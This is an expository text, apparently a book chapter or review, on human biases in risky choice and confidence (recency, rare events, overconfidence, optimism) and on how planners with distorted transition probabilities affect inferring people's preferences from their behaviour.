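The error-correction rule implies that people who learn from outcomes will usually neglect rare events, whereas people who read the odds have no reason to. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two groups. Half of the 100 students, at the Technion in Haifa, read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could sample the payoffs of each by pressing it as often as they liked before choosing one for a real payment.

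One pair offered 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The samplers chose as if the 20% chance of getting nothing were smaller than it was. Another pair offered a 2.5% chance of 32 points or a 25% chance of 3 points, and 64% of readers chose the 32-point gamble, compared with 12% of samplers. Over six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

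Small samples explain much of this. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per pair, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues tested for recency by splitting each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half and checking which half's average payoffs better predicted the final choice. The later half predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

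Later studies did not consistently reproduce the second finding. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, counted 21 studies that had looked for order effects in this kind of task. Ten reported recency, nine reported no effect and two reported primacy. They then reanalysed 80 datasets containing more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people.

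The difference between reading and sampling appeared again, but it was smaller than in the first experiment. It averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points depending on the measure, and about 20 when one option was certain and the other risky. On the first measure, it almost disappeared when both options were risky. Small samples were again the largest cause, since in 36% of cases people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But the difference persisted even when a person's sample closely matched the true probabilities.

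The later part of the sequence predicted participants' choices better than the earlier part, by between 4 and 8 percentage points, when participants could stop sampling whenever they liked. There was no reliable difference when the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

Neither of the standard explanations fits this pattern. If recency came from forgetting, it should be stronger with a fixed number of draws, because those sequences were longer on average. If it came from an error-correction rule with a constant learning rate, it should be equally strong in both settings. Wulff and colleagues suggest that people who must decide after each draw whether to continue may update a running impression, as in Hogarth and Einhorn's step-by-step tasks, while those with a fixed number of draws can wait and judge at the end.

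Alternatively, the recency may come from how people decide to stop drawing. A person might count every draw equally and stop as soon as one button is far enough ahead. The final draws create that lead, so they tend to favour the button more strongly than the earlier draws do, and an observer would see recency despite the equal weighting. Wulff and colleagues show by simulation that stopping rules of this kind can produce the effect, though they consider neither explanation fully satisfying yet. Until researchers can tell the two explanations apart, an observer can't safely infer a learning rate from the extra predictive power of late outcomes.

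### A pattern that rises and falls

The error-correction rule also predicts that the effect of an outcome fades steadily. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, instead found a wavy pattern in people who choose repeatedly and see the result each time. According to *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), people are fairly likely to choose a risky option on the first trial after it produces a rare win. The probability falls to its lowest point on the second trial, then climbs for about 15 trials before falling again.

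The error-correction rule, by contrast, predicts that the risky option will be most appealing immediately after the win and less appealing with every trial that brings no further win. The predicted trend is therefore in the wrong direction for most of the following 15 trials.

Plonsky and colleagues propose that people look for patterns. A person thinks back to earlier occasions that resembled the present one and asks what happened next, rather than relying on the latest outcomes. Because wins are rare, few earlier occasions came just after one, and those few probably didn't lead to another. The risky option therefore looks poor just after a win. As the win recedes, the present resembles more of the earlier occasions, some of which did lead to a win.

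Rare losses produce the same wave only when people also see what the option they rejected would have paid. When they see only the result of their own choice, a bad loss can make them avoid the risky option, and they then stop getting evidence that might change their minds. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on any stove again. Two people who learn in the same way can therefore respond differently to the same loss if only one of them sees what the other option would have paid.

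These results concern choices, so they don't directly show what people believed on each trial. Someone might switch options after a win because they think another win is unlikely, or because a surprise prompts them to try something else. Either way, a model with a single constant learning rate will mispredict behaviour in the trials after a rare event.

### Floods and stock returns

Button-pressing tasks last minutes and involve small sums. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) points out that people learn about many real risks both from descriptions, such as warnings, and from experience. Two economic studies suggest that recent experience still matters when the stakes are high and descriptions are available.

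Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, examined purchases of flood insurance across American communities. Purchases jumped in the year after a flood and then declined steadily to their earlier level. An error-correction rule produces the same pattern for a rare event, although over trials instead of years. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. Gallagher found that the data best fit a model in which people update by Bayes' rule but forget past floods or never knew about them. However, insurance purchases are an indirect measure of belief, because they also depend on prices and mortgage lenders' requirements.

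Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, used several decades of American household surveys to study investors. People who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares, and more pessimistic about future returns. The last result indicates that experience affected beliefs and not only the taste for risk. Malmendier and Nagel gave the return from $k$ years ago a weight proportional to

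$$(\text{age} - k)^{\lambda}$$

and estimated $\lambda$ from the data. A value of 0 would weight every year of life equally, and a positive value means recency. Their main estimates for shares were between 1 and 2.

These weights fade much more slowly than those of an error-correction rule with $a = 0.3$, and they depend on age. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, last year's return has about 8% of the total weight for a 30-year-old but only about 4% for a 60-year-old, who has more years to average over. A crash should therefore change the beliefs of young investors more, and Malmendier and Nagel found stronger effects of recent returns among the young. This result is encouraging for an observer, since age and past returns are both easy to look up. But the formula describes an average over many households and a particular kind of risk, and the laboratory results don't suggest that the same $\lambda$ would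 apply in other settings, such as learning which route to work is fastest.

### When is it reasonable to favour recent events?

If the chance of an event never changes, every past outcome is equally informative and the best estimate is the simple average. The error-correction rule produces this average when the learning rate shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of outcomes so far. A constant learning rate discards some of this information. In the earlier example, the true chance was 0.10, but the person's belief swung between 0.01 and 0.37.

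When the chance of an event does change, old outcomes become misleading. Rottman and Zhang give the examples of an allergy medicine that makes people drowsy until they develop a tolerance, and of brake pads that wear out. Suppose an event suddenly becomes more likely. After five more outcomes, an estimate updated with a learning rate of 0.3 will on average have closed 83% of the gap between the old chance and the new one, compared with 23% for a learning rate of 0.05. However, the higher rate also makes the estimate noisier when the chance hasn't changed.

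For a quantity that drifts at random and that people observe with noise, the ideal constant learning rate balances the two:

$$\frac{a^2}{1-a} = \frac{\text{variance of the drift in one step}}{\text{variance of the noise in one observation}}$$

If yearly stock returns vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a learning rate of 0.3 is ideal only when the expected return itself typically shifts by about 7 points a year. A learning rate of 0.05 is ideal when those shifts are about 1 point.

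People adjust how much they rely on recent events, but far from perfectly. In *Learning Myopia*, Jones and Sieck (2003) gave people a classification task in which each outcome was statistically related to the one before, and found that their reliance on recent outcomes adapted to the structure of the sequence. However, *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022) cites several studies in which people found it hard to detect that payoffs had changed, and gives relying too much on first experiences and relying too much on the latest ones as possible reasons.

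An observer who wants to correct for recency therefore needs to know both what has happened to a person and how fast that person thinks the world is changing. A commuter who abandons a route after one traffic jam may be overreacting to bad luck. But if the commuter has heard that roadworks are starting, the same choice reflects a reasonable expectation that the earlier, faster trips are no longer a good guide to how long the route will take.

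## Are people overconfident or underconfident?

Shah and colleagues used demonstrators who were too sure or not sure enough of the most likely outcome, instead of demonstrators biased by availability and recency. Psychologists have found people making both errors of confidence, sometimes in the same experiment. Which error appears depends on what the researchers measure, how hard the task is, and how they sort the data.

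### Performance, rank and precision

A student who gets three out of ten quiz questions right overestimates, in Moore and Healy's terms, by believing the score was five, and overplaces by believing it was the best in the class when half the class did better. Overprecision means being too sure of a belief, whether or not the belief is flattering. For example, 100 students are too sure of an unflattering belief if each is 90% sure of having scored below five but 20 of them scored above five.

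Moore and Healy measured all three errors in one experiment. They gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Participants assigned a probability to every possible score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They were paid under a rule that rewarded honest answers. The table shows their estimates just after each quiz, before they learned any scores. The last column shows how much they overestimated their lead over the other person.

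| Quizzes | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Error in own score | Error in lead over the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but also thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. The correlation between the two errors across the 18 quizzes was −0.64, so a single trait called overconfidence can't explain them.

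Overprecision did not reverse, and people were too sure of their forecasts at every level of difficulty, about others as well as themselves. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. For each forecast, Moore and Healy took the range of scores that came closest to holding 90% of the person's probability. On average, these ranges held 90.5% of the probability and covered about three of the 11 possible scores, but they contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. The gap was widest before the quiz, when people knew least and their ranges contained the score 55.1% of the time. Just after the quiz, the ranges contained it 85.6% of the time.

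Overprecision is the error most relevant to a planner's beliefs about what will happen next, but only about 31% of the studies Moore and Healy reviewed examined it, while roughly 64% examined overestimation. They also note that changing how the question is asked can reduce overprecision but doesn't turn it into underprecision.

### Why difficulty matters

Researchers call the pattern in people's estimates of their own scores the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy explain it by supposing that people start with an expectation and revise it using imperfect information. Their participants expected to score 5.36 on average. After an easy quiz, the average estimate lay about 6% of the way from the true score to that expectation, and after a hard quiz about 17%. The difference makes sense because people usually know when they have answered an easy question correctly. They know less about other people's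 scores, so their estimates of those scores stay closer to the original expectation, which produces the opposite errors when they estimate their rank.

Someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would show the same effect, so it isn't necessarily a fault in reasoning. The effect also didn't fade steadily with practice over the 18 quizzes.

Similar reversals occur outside quizzes. The Waterloo students showed the planning fallacy by underestimating how long their theses would take, but people tend to overestimate how long quick tasks will take. People also overestimate small risks, such as the risk of dying in the coming year, and are therefore underconfident about the likely outcome. The students in Haifa who sampled gambles erred the other way, so how a person learned about a risk may matter as much as its size.

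Much of the older evidence comes from general-knowledge questions. In a typical experiment, people say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. This design can't separate overestimation from overprecision, since being too sure of an answer is both. The results also depend on the choice of questions, as they did in the letter task. When researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject, overconfidence shrinks, partly because more of the questions are easy. According to Harvey (1997), some overconfidence remains even then.

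### How random error can produce both results

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, noticed that two groups of researchers sorted their data differently. Those who studied how people revise their opinions sorted judgements by the true probability and usually found underconfidence. Those who studied calibration sorted them by the probability people stated and usually found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues argued that random error in people's answers could produce both results.

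Suppose half of a set of events have a true chance of 90% and the other half have a true chance of 10%. A forecaster knows which are which but slips on one answer in five, stating 10% instead of 90% or the reverse.

If we sort the events by true probability, those with a 90% chance receive an average forecast of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, so the forecaster looks underconfident. If we sort the same events by forecast, 20% of those with a 90% forecast really had a 10% chance, so only 74% of them happen and the forecaster looks overconfident. The data are the same, and the forecaster's underlying beliefs are exactly right.

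Harvey objects that people who make this argument seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. Although the argument doesn't show that all overconfidence is an illusion, it makes the size of the error hard to judge from calibration data. The same doubt applies to Moore and Healy's 73.1%, because it comes from comparing people's stated confidence with how often they were right.

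If people err only when they put a number on a belief, their actions may still reflect an accurate belief. An observer who built the measured bias into the planner to infer their preferences would then be correcting for a mistake that doesn't affect behaviour. If the belief itself fluctuates at random, the result is closer to the random error that Boltzmann rationality already allows for.

### The strength and weight of evidence

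Random error is one explanation for finding both overconfidence and underconfidence. Griffin and Tversky offer another in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They argue that people respond too much to the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and too little to its weight (how much of it there is or how reliable it is). For example, the warmth of a reference letter impresses readers too much compared with the writer's credibility.

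Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a grant report that includes a draft of the paper, describes an experiment with 16 Stanford students. They imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They then saw the results of several samples of spins and judged the probability that the coin favoured heads. The best judge won $20.

For this coin, only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. Three more heads than tails gives odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, however many spins there were. The students' answers depended heavily on the proportion instead:

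| Heads and tails | Correct probability that the coin favours heads | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 4 and 1 | 77% | 80% |
| 6 and 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 and 7 | 77% | 60% |

In a regression on all 12 samples, the proportion of heads had nearly six times as much influence as the number of spins, when the two should have had equal influence. The effect was large, though the experiment was very small.

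In another experiment in the draft, 40 students were also told how likely it was, before any spins, that the coin was biased towards heads. They gave this information less than half the weight they gave the spins. When a heads bias was unlikely to begin with, seven heads in ten spins left them 60% sure of it, although the correct answer was 36%. When it was likely to begin with, the same result left them 85% sure, although the correct answer was 98%.

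Griffin and Tversky use this idea to reconcile two older lines of research. Experimenters who found people too cautious had mostly shown them large samples of moderately strong evidence, while those who found people jumping to conclusions had studied striking results from small samples. People are likely to be too sure after one vivid experience and not sure enough after a long, undramatic record.

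### Weak signals and strong signals

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports a much larger set of experiments, which varied how informative a single piece of evidence was. The experimenters told 500 people about two decks of cards, the first with more spades and the second with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. If 55% of the cards in the first deck are spades and 55% in the second are diamonds, a person who sees a spade should be 55% sure that it came from the first deck. The experimenters varied this figure from barely above 50% to about 95%.

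Almost everyone changed their belief in the right direction, but they did not distinguish enough between weak and strong evidence. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. If $S$ is the log odds that a card should produce, the fitted curve for the log odds people acted on is

$$S_{\text{perceived}} = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

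Converting some values back into probabilities gives:

| Correct probability after seeing the card | Probability implied by the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

People switched from overconfidence to underconfidence at 64%. Doubling the strength of a very weak signal moves a belief by only a percentage point or so, while the errors for strong signals reach about seven points. Underconfidence is therefore the more serious of the two errors when a decision depends on the probability itself. (Many small overreactions can still add up if weak news keeps arriving.)

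Augenblick and colleagues explain that earlier experiments mostly found people underreacting because researchers had left out the range of signals where people overreact. In a survey of 21 papers on this research, none of the comparable experiments with a single card or ball had used a signal below 60%.

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they treat its strength as closer to average than it is. In line with this, the effect was larger among people with less practice at the task and those who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning. The experiment also reproduced the finding that several weak signals move people less than one strong signal containing the same information. This reduction was about the same at every signal strength, so it seems to be a separate effect.

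A follow-up in 2024 with another 500 people gave the same result when one deck was less likely than the other at the start. An experiment in which 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game progressed also gave this result. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, while one in the fourth is strong evidence. The fans overreacted early and underreacted late. Betting market prices for about 260,000 sporting events and stock index option prices over roughly 20 years showed a similar pattern, though prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

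Whether people overreact or underreact to information also depends on what they are asked. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when they inferred the hidden state of the world but overreacted when they revised a forecast of a future outcome. Choosing an action requires a forecast, so when people plan, they may err in the opposite direction from the card results. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) explains such differences with a model of limited attention and mental processing, which predicts overreaction in complex settings with noisy signals.

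### The illusion of control

People may also misjudge how much their own actions affect what happens. In a 1975 experiment by Langer, office workers who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it back, while those who had been given a ticket without choosing wanted an average of $1.96. Langer called this an illusion of control, and many textbooks repeat the result.

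Langer's finding of an illusion of control has not held up well. A 2015 blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes a 1995 paper that reported four failed attempts to replicate her result and a related one. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants for *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it actually improved their chances. Where choosing seemed to have an effect, some participants already believed that the identical options were different and chose accordingly.

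People who have partial control sometimes overestimate it and sometimes underestimate it. Collins's *The illusion of the illusion of control* describes an experiment by Gino, Sharek and Moore in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen with varying reliability. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it at 85%, and were accurate at 100%. Their estimates of partial control were drawn towards the middle, which resembles the hard-easy effect.

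### Optimism about good outcomes

Optimism, a separate error from all of these, means overestimating the chance of a good outcome, whether or not that outcome is the most likely one. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, trace one form of it to how people learn from results. In many experiments, people change their estimates more after results that are better than expected, or that support the choice they made, than after disappointing ones.

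The error-correction rule for learning a probability can show what follows. Let $a_+$ be the learning rate after a win and $a_-$ the rate after a loss. If the true chance of a win is $p$, the believed chance $v$ settles on average where the upward and downward changes balance:

$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{a_+}{a_-} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

As a hypothetical example, someone who learns three times as fast from wins as from losses overstates the odds of winning by a factor of three. They believe a 10% chance of winning is 25%, a 50% chance is 75%, and a 90% chance is 96%. More experience doesn't remove the error, because they keep learning faster from wins than from losses.

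People also exaggerate some rare dangers, so they are not always optimistic. Moore and Healy note that smokers overestimate their risk of lung cancer but believe it is lower than other smokers' risk.

### Confidence in choices learned from experience

People can remain overconfident in their choices even when they get frequent feedback. In one kind of experiment, people choose repeatedly between symbols, learn from the results which one pays better, and say how sure they are that they chose correctly. They tend to be too sure, and they are surer when trying to win money than when trying to avoid losing it. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* found this difference in two experiments, although people learned equally well in both situations. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* also found no difference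 in accuracy in a later experiment with 40 people.

*Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes* (2023) offers an explanation for both biases. Confidence in a choice should depend on how much better the chosen option seems than the alternative. A model that overweights the learned value of the chosen option reproduced the pattern of confidence judgements in several experiments.

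Suppose the chosen option is worth 0.75 and the other 0.25 when money can be won, and −0.25 and −0.75 when it can be lost. The difference is 0.5 in both cases. If the person multiplies the value of the chosen option by 1.5, the difference becomes 0.875 for gains and 0.375 for losses, so the person feels surer of the choice when money can be won. The example is invented and leaves out another feature of the model, which is that people learn values relative to the situation they are in.

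The same model included a tendency to learn more from results that confirm a choice, which raises the value of the chosen option further. People whose choices showed more biased learning also had more biased confidence. *Motivated beliefs may root in biased (reinforcement) learning* (Lebreton and Palminteri, 2023) suggests that such learning may underlie some beliefs that people seem to hold because they find them attractive.

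### Which errors could a simulated planner represent?

An overconfident planner is a reasonable model of overprecision when a person's best guess is right, but people can also be very sure of the wrong thing. In the late-paper calculation, the student who took the week off mistook a 10% chance of meeting the deadline for a 90% chance. An overconfident planner would put that chance below 10%, and an underconfident planner would raise it towards 50% but never past it, so neither can represent the planning fallacy at its most severe.

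The underconfident planner fits more findings than its name might suggest. It could represent people who underreact to strong evidence or exaggerate small risks. It also fits the mouse-clicking experiment at both 15% and 85%, because people were not sure enough of the more likely result in either case. It does not fit the people who saw some control where there was none, because rescaling a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

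A planner with one fixed degree of confidence can't reproduce the results of the card experiment, where people were overconfident below 64% and underconfident above it. An underconfident planner would still capture the larger errors in a task where actions usually have their intended effect. This assumes that people judge the results of their own actions the same way they judge which deck a card came from, which they may not, because the first is forecasting and the second is inference.

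These planners cannot represent some findings about confidence. A model of only one person cannot represent that person overrating their rank among other people. The planners also leave out a person's confidence that they chose correctly, which is a judgement about the choice and can exist alongside accurate beliefs about what each action will lead to.

Optimism is a harder problem. The learner who overstates the odds of winning by a factor of three is overconfident in the more likely outcome when the true chance of a win is 90%, and underconfident in it when the chance is 10%. To know which way the belief is wrong, an observer must know which outcome the person regards as good, which is what preference inference is meant to discover.

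## How are overconfident and underconfident beliefs written into a model of a person?

Shah and colleagues tested their methods on simulated people moving around a grid. Some squares carry positive or negative rewards, and at each step the person moves in one of four directions or stays put. On every move there is a chance that the person slips sideways instead, so someone who misjudges that chance will choose different routes from someone who knows it.

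Shah and colleagues could not apply availability and recency to this task because their simulated people plan from a complete description of the grid, so they have no memories to search and no series of past slips to weigh. The researchers instead used an overconfident planner and an underconfident one. The overconfident planner exaggerates the chance of the most likely next state, so it takes the shortest route to a reward even when a slip would land it in a large area of negative reward. The underconfident planner underestimates that chance and takes a long detour around dangers it would probably never have met.

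Shah and colleagues did not propose these planners as a theory of human judgement. They used them to test whether a method could handle a bias that was not specified in advance, and for that a planner only has to be wrong in a consistent way. To correct for the beliefs of actual people, an observer also needs the planner's errors to resemble theirs. Shah and colleagues warned that real people might have quite different biases from their examples.

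In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah discussed why the error belongs to the planner when so many biases seem to be mistakes about the world. He admitted he had chosen the kind of bias he had some idea how to handle. But he argued that a planner can take the true model of the world, distort it, and plan with the distorted version. Filan objected that people don't have an exact model of the world in their heads, and Shah agreed.

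For preference inference, it doesn't matter whether a person ever knew the true probabilities, as long as the distortion produces the beliefs they act on. But the approach requires a rule that turns the true probabilities into the false ones. If a person's beliefs depend on something else, such as which accidents they have heard about, no such rule will produce those beliefs.

### The confidence exponent

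Shah and colleagues changed the transition probabilities that their planners use. They describe the change in words and give the exact rule only in their released code. More than one rule would match the description. For example, an overconfident planner could move half of every other outcome's probability onto the most likely outcome.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an explicit rule, which they present as a model of the illusion of control:

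$$P^{n}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)^{\,n}}{\sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s,a)^{\,n}}$$

Here $P$ is the true probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. To get the person's beliefs, the model raises the probability of each possible next state to the power $n$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. When $n$ is 1, the probabilities stay the same. When $n$ is above 1, the person is overconfident, and as $n$ grows without limit, they become certain of the most likely outcome. When $n$ is between 0 and 1, the person is underconfident, and as $n$ approaches 0, their beliefs approach equal probabilities for every possible outcome.

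In Chan and colleagues' grid, a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in one of the two adjacent directions otherwise. If the two adjacent directions are equally likely, someone with $n = 2$ believes the move will work 97% of the time, and someone with $n = 0.5$ believes it will work 59% of the time.

The rule also changes the relative odds of the unlikely outcomes. If one slip has a probability of 0.15 and another 0.05, the first is three times as likely, but a person with $n = 2$ believes it is nine times as likely. A planner that moved half of each slip's probability onto the intended outcome would keep the ratio at three. Two planners can therefore be equally overconfident about the most likely outcome but assign different probabilities to the slips.

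The false probabilities replace the true ones in the value calculation:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P^{n}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_n(s',a')\,\big]$$

This is the earlier equation for an optimal planner, except that the reward can now depend on where the person ends up. Chan and colleagues solve it by value iteration, which starts from rough values and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each application uses the false probabilities, so a person who misjudges the next step also misjudges every later one.

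### A path with a possible fall

A single choice shows how the exponent affects an inference. Suppose a person who takes a path has a 0.8 probability of reaching somewhere worth 1 and a 0.2 probability of falling, which is worth $-c$. Staying home is worth 0. The observer knows the probabilities and wants to infer $c$, which measures how much the person minds falling.

A person with exponent $n$ takes the path if they believe it is worth more than staying home:

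$$\frac{0.8^{n} \times 1 - 0.2^{n} \times c}{0.8^{n} + 0.2^{n}} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad c < 4^{n}$$

The 4 is the true odds of a safe trip, 0.8 to 0.2. The same choice therefore implies very different limits on $c$:

| Exponent | Believed chance of a safe trip | If the person takes the path | If the person stays home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (underconfident) | 67% | $c$ is below 2 | $c$ is above 2 |
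| 1 (accurate) | 80% | $c$ is below 4 | $c$ is above 4 |
| 2 (overconfident) | 94% | $c$ is below 16 | $c$ is above 16 |

Suppose a fall would lower the person's utility by 10 and their exponent is 2. They take the path, and an observer who assumes accurate beliefs concludes that a fall would lower their utility by less than 4. If a fall would lower it by only 3 but the exponent is 0.5, the person stays home, and the same observer concludes that a fall would lower it by more than 4. Such an observer will underestimate how much overconfident people mind getting hurt and overestimate how much underconfident people do.

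The size of the mistake depends on the true odds. If the path were safe 51% of the time, the limit on $c$ would be about 1.02 for $n = 0.5$ and 1.08 for $n = 2$, so the exponent would hardly matter. If it were safe 999 times in 1,000, the limit would be about 32 for $n = 0.5$, 999 for $n = 1$ and nearly a million for $n = 2$. An observer who gets the exponent slightly wrong can therefore badly misjudge people's preferences about rare disasters, where those preferences may matter most.

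These are hard limits because the person always picks the option that looks better. With Boltzmann rationality, the person picks it more often than not. The exponent affects which option looks better, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks it. Suppose $c$ is 8 and $\beta$ is 1. Someone with accurate beliefs values the path at −0.8 and takes it 31% of the time. No positive $\beta$ would make them take it more than half the time. Someone with $n = 2$ values the path at 0.47 and takes it 62% of the time. If their $\beta$ rises, they make this mistake more often.

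### Tilting probabilities towards good outcomes

Chan and colleagues model optimism separately. In this version, the believed probability of an outcome depends on how much the person values it:

$$P^{\omega}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\; e^{\,\omega\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,]}$$

The term in square brackets is the reward for reaching state $s'$ plus the discounted value $V(s')$ of what can follow. The parameter $\omega$ is positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist and 0 for someone with accurate beliefs. These probabilities enter the value calculation in the same place as those produced by the exponent.

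Optimism and overconfidence look alike when the good outcome is the likely one. They differ when the odds are reversed, so that the path is safe only 20% of the time. An overconfident person with $n = 2$ then gives a safe trip a 6% chance, and takes the path only if $c$ is below 1/16. Someone with accurate beliefs takes it if $c$ is below 1/4, and an underconfident person with $n = 0.5$ takes it if $c$ is below 1/2. The overconfident person is the most cautious of the three because they are surest of falling, whereas an optimist would still exaggerate the chance of a safe trip.

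The labels "risky" and "cautious" therefore suit the two planners only where actions usually succeed, as they do in the grids. The name "illusion of control" has the same limitation. Someone who thinks they control a process they barely affect should overestimate a 20% chance of success, but an exponent above 1 makes them underestimate it.

The tilt represents optimism better, but it behaves oddly when the stakes are large. On the original path, it changes the believed odds of a safe trip from 4 to

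$$4\,e^{\,\omega(1+c)}$$

A mild pessimist with $\omega = -0.1$ takes the path if $c$ is below about 2.7, which is reasonable. An optimist with $\omega = 0.05$ takes it if $c$ is below about 5.5, stays home if $c$ is between 5.5 and about 49, and takes it again above 49. With $\omega = 0.1$, they take the path however bad the fall would be. Optimists accept even the worst falls because their believed chance of a fall shrinks exponentially as $c$ rises, while $c$ itself rises only linearly. It seems unlikely that making a fall deadlier would generally tempt people onto the path, although some people do refuse to think about terrible possibilities.

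The effect of $\omega$ also depends on the units of reward. Chan and colleagues set it to 3.16 in one illustration, a grid where rewards are worth up to 4 and falling into a hole gives −10. A person with accurate beliefs moves away from the hole, while the optimist heads for the larger reward. On the path above, with an $\omega$ of 3.16 and a reward of −10 for falling, the person would put the chance of a fall at less than one in a trillion. Doubling every reward would double the tilt, but it would not change the person's beliefs if they were modelled with the exponent instead.

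With the exponent, the observer can work out the person's beliefs once and use them to test every candidate reward function. But with the tilt, the observer must calculate beliefs and values together for every candidate, because each candidate implies different beliefs. A person who doesn't mind falling, for example, has no reason to deny that it might happen. Calculating them together partly addresses the problem that optimism depends on what the person wants, but only if people's beliefs follow the formula.

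Researchers don't always distinguish the two ideas. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) define overconfidence for their experiment as overestimating the chance of desirable outcomes, which is closer to the tilt than to the exponent. An observer who used an exponent above 1 to represent that overconfidence would be modelling a different error.

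### Rankings, impossible events and memory

A positive exponent $n$ never changes which of two next states a person thinks is likelier, but availability can. In the letter-position task, people guessed odds of 2 to 1 for K when the true odds were 1 to 2. Only an exponent of −1 would turn the true odds into that guess, and it would also reverse every ranking that people get right.

The exponent also keeps equal probabilities equal. Suppose a walker is as likely to slip on ice as to trip on a root, and saw a friend slip on the ice yesterday. Availability would make the ice seem more dangerous than the root, but the exponent can only make both accidents seem likelier or both seem less likely.

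The exponent also cannot make a person believe in something impossible, because a probability of zero stays at zero. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers a person who wrongly thinks that a grid wraps around, so that walking off one edge brings them back at the opposite one. This person may judge the chance of slipping accurately and still choose a hopeless route.

The exponent also doesn't depend on what has happened to the person. Protte and colleagues had people pilot a surveillance drone over ten road junctions and decide how many rounds, up to eight, to fly over each. An extra round could improve the picture, but by less in later rounds. A substantial share of people flew too many rounds and another substantial share flew too few, even though they saw the results immediately. Participants also showed signs of the hot hand fallacy, the belief that a run of successes makes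 the next success more likely when the events are independent.

A fixed exponent could describe someone who generally flew too much or too little, at least when success was more likely than failure. It gives the same belief after three successes as after three failures, so it could not describe the hot hand.

The error-correction rule described earlier shows how far a person's exponent would have to move. In the rare-event example, an exponent of about 0.24 turns the true 10% into the highest belief, 37%, and an exponent of about 2.1 turns it into the lowest, 1%.

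### Long plans and finely divided outcomes

The rule about rankings applies only to single next states. Over a longer plan, small errors at each step can add up to a reversal. Suppose a person must get through ten stretches of a path, each safe with probability 0.8, so the true chance of a safe trip is 11%. Someone with $n = 2$ believes each stretch is 94% safe and puts the chance of a safe trip at 55%, so they think they will probably arrive even though they will probably fall. Someone with $n = 0.5$ puts the chance at less than 2%.

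This lets the overconfident planner represent the late paper after all. If meeting the deadline takes ten good days in a row, each with an 80% chance, a student with $n = 3$ believes they have an 86% chance of finishing on time, close to the 90% in the earlier example. The explanation also fits the finding of Buehler and colleagues that people think mainly about how the plan will unfold. But it only works if the student can't make up for a bad day, and the observer has to know how the student divides up the work.

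The person's modelled beliefs also depend on how the observer divides up the outcomes. On the single-step path, an underconfident person with $n = 0.5$ believes that a safe trip has a 67% chance. Now suppose the observer lists ten different places where the person could land after a fall, each with a probability of 0.02. The total chance of falling is still 20%, but the formula now puts the person's belief in a safe trip at only 39%. Arriving safely is still the most likely single outcome, but the person believes that they will probably fall somewhere.

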